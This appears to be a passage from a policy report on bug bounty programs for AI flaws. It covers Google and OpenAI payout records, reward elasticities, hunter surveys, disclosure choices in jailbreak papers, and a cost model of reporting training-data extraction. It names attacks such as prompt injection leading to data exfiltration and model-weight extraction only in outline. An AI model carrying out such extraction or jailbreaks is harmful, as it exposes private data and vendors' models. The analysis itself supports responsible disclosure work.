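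Rejected reports mostly stay out of public view. The researcher whose Grok reports xAI closed published his findings, but someone who gave up after a rejection would leave no public record. Neither would someone who accepted a bounty and a confidentiality clause, so published papers are poor evidence of the effects of bounties.

Suppose that 20 people each find a way to extract private data from a model. Ten take a bounty and say nothing in public, six do nothing, three warn the vendor without a bounty and then publish, and one publishes without a warning. Half of the finders took a bounty, but the public sees only the four published findings. Because three of those four were reported to the vendor for no money, readers might conclude that bounties make no difference. The public would see the same four findings if the ten who took bounties had told no one.

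## What program records, surveys and economic models show

Company records could in principle show how many people report training-data extraction and model theft privately, including those who take a bounty and never publish their findings. The totals that Google and OpenAI publish don't show this, because neither company separates these reports from reports of other flaws.

### What Google and OpenAI have counted

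In the first year after it published its AI criteria, Google received over 140 reports about generative AI and paid more than $50,000 for them, or about $360 per report. About one in six led a product team to make a change, which Google said was similar to the rate in its other programs. If Google paid only for those 23 or so reports, the average payment was about $2,100.

Google pays much more per report at bugSWAT, its invitation-only hacking events. Google (2025) gave figures for an event on language models in its review of 2024, and Google gave figures for a Tokyo event on AI in its review of 2025:

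| Source of reports | Reports | Total paid | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI reports, first year | Over 140 | Over $50,000 | About $360 |
| Event on language models | 35 | Over $87,000 | About $2,500 |
| Tokyo AI event, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |

The gap probably has a lot to do with who attends, since Google often aims these events at its best researchers. The gap is also weak evidence about extraction. One of the findings Google singled out from the language model event went "from prompt injection to data exfiltration" in Bard, its chatbot at the time, and probably didn't involve memorized text.

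Kotsovinos and Flynn put Google's payments for AI issues at over $430,000 by October 2025, but the three amounts in the table alone add up to about $537,000. Their figure may exclude some of the event rewards.

News reports also disagree about 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes over $890,000 to the AI program. Heise's *Google*, a German report on the same data, gives $390,000 for the dedicated program and $890,000 for AI flaws over the whole year. Heise's version makes more sense, because the dedicated program only opened in October. Either way, rewards for AI flaws made up about 5% of the $17.1 million Google paid that year. The Tokyo event may account for nearly half of the AI rewards.

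OpenAI's record comes mostly from journalists who copied the running count on Bugcrowd's page. OpenAI had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, according to eWeek, and 417 about a year later, according to Quinn. It rewarded about as many reports in that year as in the previous two.

OpenAI had raised its maximum reward fivefold at the start of that year, which may explain some of the increase. But the average payout in early 2026 was less than half what it had been just after the program opened, so most participants were evidently not earning more. OpenAI also had more products to test by then, and AI tools had made reports much easier to write.

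Even a count of reports for each type of flaw would need careful interpretation. OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd exclude most findings about the content of responses, so a count of zero for training-data extraction might only mean that researchers did not submit findings they thought were excluded.

### How reports respond to higher rewards

Google's records are more useful for the narrower question of how many more reports a company receives when it pays more. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward. An elasticity of 1 means doubling the reward doubles the number of reports.

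Wang and colleagues, who all have Google affiliations, used the company's private data on 957 bugs from 487 researchers in 2023 and 2024. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for the most sensitive targets, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. The average payment per bug across the affected programs went from $1,507 to $4,175, a rise of 177%. The number of bugs went from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, a rise of 36.6%:

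36.6% / 177% ≈ 0.21

So doubling the reward would bring in only about a fifth more bugs, and even that may overstate the effect. The researchers found no statistically significant jump in the total number of bugs at the time of the change, and the increase disappeared when they removed bugs in Google's cloud products.

The response was much stronger for the best bugs by some measures. Tier 0 bugs had an estimated elasticity of 7.24, though the count rose by only three a month and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good had an elasticity of 1.34. But bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity had an elasticity of only 0.24, about the same as bugs in general. Google had raised rewards most for Tier 0, so people seem to have shifted their efforts toward the higher rewards.

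The number of newcomers per month barely changed, but a few of them were very productive, and experienced participants found more of the valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two types of researcher. Professionals treat bounties as a major source of income and respond to changes in the size of rewards. Incidental researchers come across a bug while using a product and need only enough money to make reporting it worth the trouble.

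An older study of a different market gives a similar overall number. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used data from HackerOne, where Ng worked. An earlier thesis with the same title estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median hacker. It used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate the effect of the reward from other differences between programs. The thesis also found that new programs draw reports away from existing ones, so some of what a company gains by paying more may come at other companies' expense.

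### What carries over to extraction and theft

These elasticities can't predict what happens when a company starts paying for a kind of finding that it used to reject, because they are based on percentage changes in the reward, and a rise from nothing to $1,000 can't be expressed as a percentage. When a company adds a kind of finding to its program's scope, researchers also learn that someone will read their reports, and they may gain legal protection.

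Wang and colleagues' main result from Google's data isn't about AI reports. Until October 2025, those reports belonged to the Abuse VRP, whose rewards didn't change in July 2024, and the study used that program as part of its comparison group. The study also excluded bugs from live events and grants, and Google paid a large share of its AI rewards at live events.

One study found that very few researchers moved between Google's bug bounty programs, probably because the programs cover different software. If that holds for AI, a new reward for training-data extraction wouldn't attract many people who currently look for flaws in web applications. It might matter more to researchers who come across such flaws by chance, such as the people who noticed ChatGPT's strange output in August 2023.

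Extra reports can also be less useful when a flaw has no simple patch. In ordinary software, a company that pays for a bug report can fix the bug, and the next researcher has to find another. Memorized text stays in the model's weights, so higher rewards could bring in a hundred more reports without making the model much safer. Partial model theft is closer to an ordinary software bug in this respect.

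The same difference affects how useful publication deadlines are. A deadline is meant to make the vendor work faster, which helps only if the vendor has a fix to ship. Google and OpenAI could change their APIs to hinder the last-layer attack, but the book extraction method still worked on some systems after 90 days. A longer deadline might have helped or might only have delayed the paper.

### What bug hunters say they want

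In 2016, a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, surveyed 414 security researchers and 285 technology vendors. According to NTIA's *2016 Vulnerability Management & Disclosure* (2016), 92% of the researchers used some form of coordinated disclosure, and 60% worried about legal action when they disclosed a flaw.

CyberScoop's *Hackers expect replies, not rewards, for finding bugs* reports on a government working group's survey in which 70% of respondents expected the vendor to communicate with them and only 15% expected a bounty. Frustration over poor communication was the most common reason for publishing without the vendor's agreement, which suggests that a company could prevent some early publication by answering its email. But the survey is ten years old, bounties were less common then, and people who never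 coordinate with vendors may have been less inclined to answer a government group's questions.

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, studied people who take part in bounties. They asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24. From the ratings they calculated a "worth" for each factor. The chance that a hunter ranks one factor above another is the first factor's worth divided by the sum of the two. For choosing a program, the results included:

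| Factor | Worth |
|---|---|
| Scope | 0.156 |
| Expected reward | 0.120 |
| Legal safe harbor | 0.098 |
| Permission to publish after the fix | 0.027 |

Hunters therefore rank scope above expected reward about 57% of the time (0.156 / 0.276), and above permission to publish about 85% of the time. Among the general benefits of bug hunting, they ranked money first, learning second and reputation second to last. They valued reading other people's published reports, which is how many of them learn, but cared much less whether a program would let them publish their own.

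The interviews are good evidence that scope influences where bounty hunters look for bugs. Most interviewees preferred a wide scope because it gave them more places to find something. The interviews are weaker evidence about what someone does after finding a flaw that is out of scope. Two interviewees said they might not report a potential bug at all, to avoid an argument about scope, but that doesn't imply they would post it publicly or sell it to criminals, the outcomes companies usually worry about.

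Only four of the 56 hunters listed safe harbor as a factor in choosing a program, but the larger group rated it fairly highly, and 16 of the 24 interviewees called programs without it risky. Akgul and colleagues suggest that hunters notice it mainly when it is missing. Legal threats ranked near the bottom of the list of challenges, perhaps because hunters already avoid companies that might sue.

The sample is young and mostly part-time. Of the 159 people who rated the factors, 124 were under 30, and only 19 had a professional, master's or doctoral degree. Many academics would presumably rank reputation and permission to publish much higher because their jobs depend on papers, so it would be a mistake to apply these rankings to the people who wrote the extraction papers.

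### How AI researchers explain their disclosures

There seems to be no comparable survey of people who study AI models. The nearest substitute is the short disclosure statements in their papers. Four recent papers on attacks that change a model's behavior, which most bounty programs exclude, are evenly split on disclosure.

Two of the teams reported their findings to the model providers. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which describes an automated system for attacking language models, states that the researchers reported every vulnerability before publication. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes sending providers the prompts, the responses and an explanation of each failure. The paper notes that providers distinguish model-behavior issues from infrastructure flaws, and places its findings in the first group. The researchers reported them even though such issues usually don't qualify for a bounty.

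The other two papers were published without advance warning to vendors. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI over long conversations. Its author did not notify the companies, on the grounds that the jailbreaks used widely known methods and revealed no new technical vulnerability. *REPRO* (2026), about a program that automatically improves attack prompts, gives a similar reason, saying that the harmful behaviors came from public benchmarks vendors already know about and the attack strategies came from published research. The researchers released their code but not the full set of attacks, and said they would notify vendors if they found new attack structures.

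None of these statements gives the lack of a bounty as a reason. The distinction is whether a finding is new. That could matter for training-data extraction, because someone who gets a model to reproduce private text could argue that memorization is already well known, though this would be a poor excuse if the text included the tenant's letter.

Four papers are far too few to estimate how common each practice is. Researchers also write these statements partly for reviewers and would not give inconvenience as a reason in an ethics section.

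### A small model of one researcher's choice

Economic models of bounties mostly treat crime as the alternative to reporting a flaw. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a company's decision whether to offer a bounty when hackers might exploit its flaws for money. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) uses game theory to study how bounties affect vendors and hackers, including malicious ones. Crime is a sensible alternative to consider when a flaw opens a bank's database, but for someone who has extracted a letter from a chatbot's training data, the obvious alternative is to publish a paper or a blog post.

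A simpler model fits that case better. Suppose a researcher already has a finding and can report it and publish after 90 days, report it and stay silent indefinitely, or publish at once. The value of each choice in dollars is:

- Report, then publish: pR + (1 − s)C − L
- Report and stay silent: pR − L
- Publish at once: C − M

R is the reward and p is the chance of getting it. C is the value of publication to the researcher, and s is the share of that value they expect to lose by waiting, mainly because someone else might publish first. L is the expected legal cost of reporting, including the risk of losing an account, and M is the corresponding cost of publishing immediately.

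These numbers are invented. An academic values publication at $20,000 and a bounty hunter values it at $1,000. Waiting to publish reduces that value by 10%. Publishing at once has an expected legal cost of $3,000. Reporting the finding has the same expected legal cost without a safe harbor, but only $500 with one. A program that covers the finding pays $5,000 half the time, so the expected reward is $2,500.

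A researcher who does nothing earns $0, and one who reports and then publishes despite a program's confidentiality rule loses both the reward and the safe harbor.

| Researcher and terms | Report, then publish | Report, stay silent | Publish at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic: excluded, no safe harbor | $15,000 | −$3,000 | $17,000 | Publish at once |
| Academic: excluded, safe harbor | $17,500 | −$500 | $17,000 | Report, then publish |
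| Academic: covered, may publish | $20,000 | $2,000 | $17,000 | Report, then publish |
| Academic: covered, must stay silent | $15,000 | $2,000 | $17,000 | Publish at once |
| Hunter: excluded, no safe harbor | −$2,100 | −$3,000 | −$2,000 | Do nothing |
| Hunter: excluded, safe harbor | $400 | −$500 | −$2,000 | Report, then publish |
| Hunter: covered, may publish | $2,900 | $2,000 | −$2,000 | Report, then publish |
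| Hunter: covered, must stay silent | −$2,100 | $2,000 | −$2,000 | Report, stay silent |

Once a safe harbor gives the academic legal protection, she reports her finding whether or not the program pays her. OpenAI's terms for research on model issues are roughly like this, although its confidentiality rule may affect her decision. If a company starts paying for her finding but demands indefinite silence, she goes back to publishing immediately. Widening a program's scope can therefore make early publication more likely if the new terms are strict enough.

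The hunter, by contrast, does not report the finding to the vendor if he has neither coverage nor protection. With protection alone, he gains $400 by reporting, but the work of writing a decent report could easily outweigh that. Coverage makes reporting clearly worthwhile, and he agrees to keep the finding confidential if the program requires it.

It is possible to work out how large a reward would have to be to change someone's mind. Reporting and then publishing beats publishing at once when:

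pR + (M − L) > sC

The left side is the expected reward plus the legal cost the researcher avoids by reporting, and the right side is the cost of waiting. With a safe harbor, the academic avoids $2,500 in legal cost and loses $2,000 by waiting, so she needs no reward.

If another team is working on the same attack and waiting would cost the researcher 30% of the publication's value, or $6,000, she would need an expected reward of more than $3,500. If she has an even chance of getting the reward, it would have to be more than $7,000. The $4,000 that Microsoft appears to offer for extracting a confidential record wouldn't be enough. Google's $15,000 maximum for data exfiltration would be enough if Google counts memorized text and she expects the full amount.

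A researcher would need an expected reward of $17,500 to give up publishing her paper, or a $35,000 reward if she had a 50% chance of receiving it. Anthropic's jailbreak program has a top reward of $35,000 and requires consent to publish, but it doesn't cover extraction. The rewards that vendors publish specifically for training-data extraction or model theft are all far lower.

Small changes in the estimates can change the academic's best choice, because her top two options are often only a few thousand dollars apart. The cost of waiting is especially uncertain. A team that warns the vendor on the day it submits to a conference might lose almost nothing, because review may take months, but a team that wants to post its paper online the same week could lose a lot.

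### Norms, employers and the wish for a fix

The model leaves out reasons for reporting other than money and legal risk. Many security researchers think that publishing without a warning is wrong, or know that their colleagues do. If the academic would pay $5,000 to avoid breaking that norm, reporting and then publishing is worth $20,000 to her even without coverage or a safe harbor. She would then choose it under every set of terms in the table, so a change of scope would not affect her decision.

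A wish to see the flaw fixed has the same effect, and a wish to leave it open has the opposite effect. Finlayson and colleagues, for example, saw some value in leaving the last-layer leak open. If the academic agreed and counted helping the vendor close the leak as a $4,000 loss, reporting would be worth at most $16,000 to her under the terms in the table, so she would always publish at once.

Where researchers work can change nearly every number in an economic model of disclosure. Most of the team that recovered a layer of OpenAI's models worked at Google DeepMind, so publishing early would have harmed their own employer, and having a colleague at OpenAI presumably made a lawsuit unlikely. People in that position would wait for the fix with or without a bounty, so their behavior is almost no evidence of what a graduate student with no contacts would do.

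These motives also make a company's own records misleading. Suppose a vendor adds training-data extraction to its scope and receives 30 reports the following year. If researchers would have emailed 20 of them to the vendor anyway, the change produced only ten new reports. The vendor could roughly estimate the change's effect by asking each reporter what they would have done if the program had excluded the finding.
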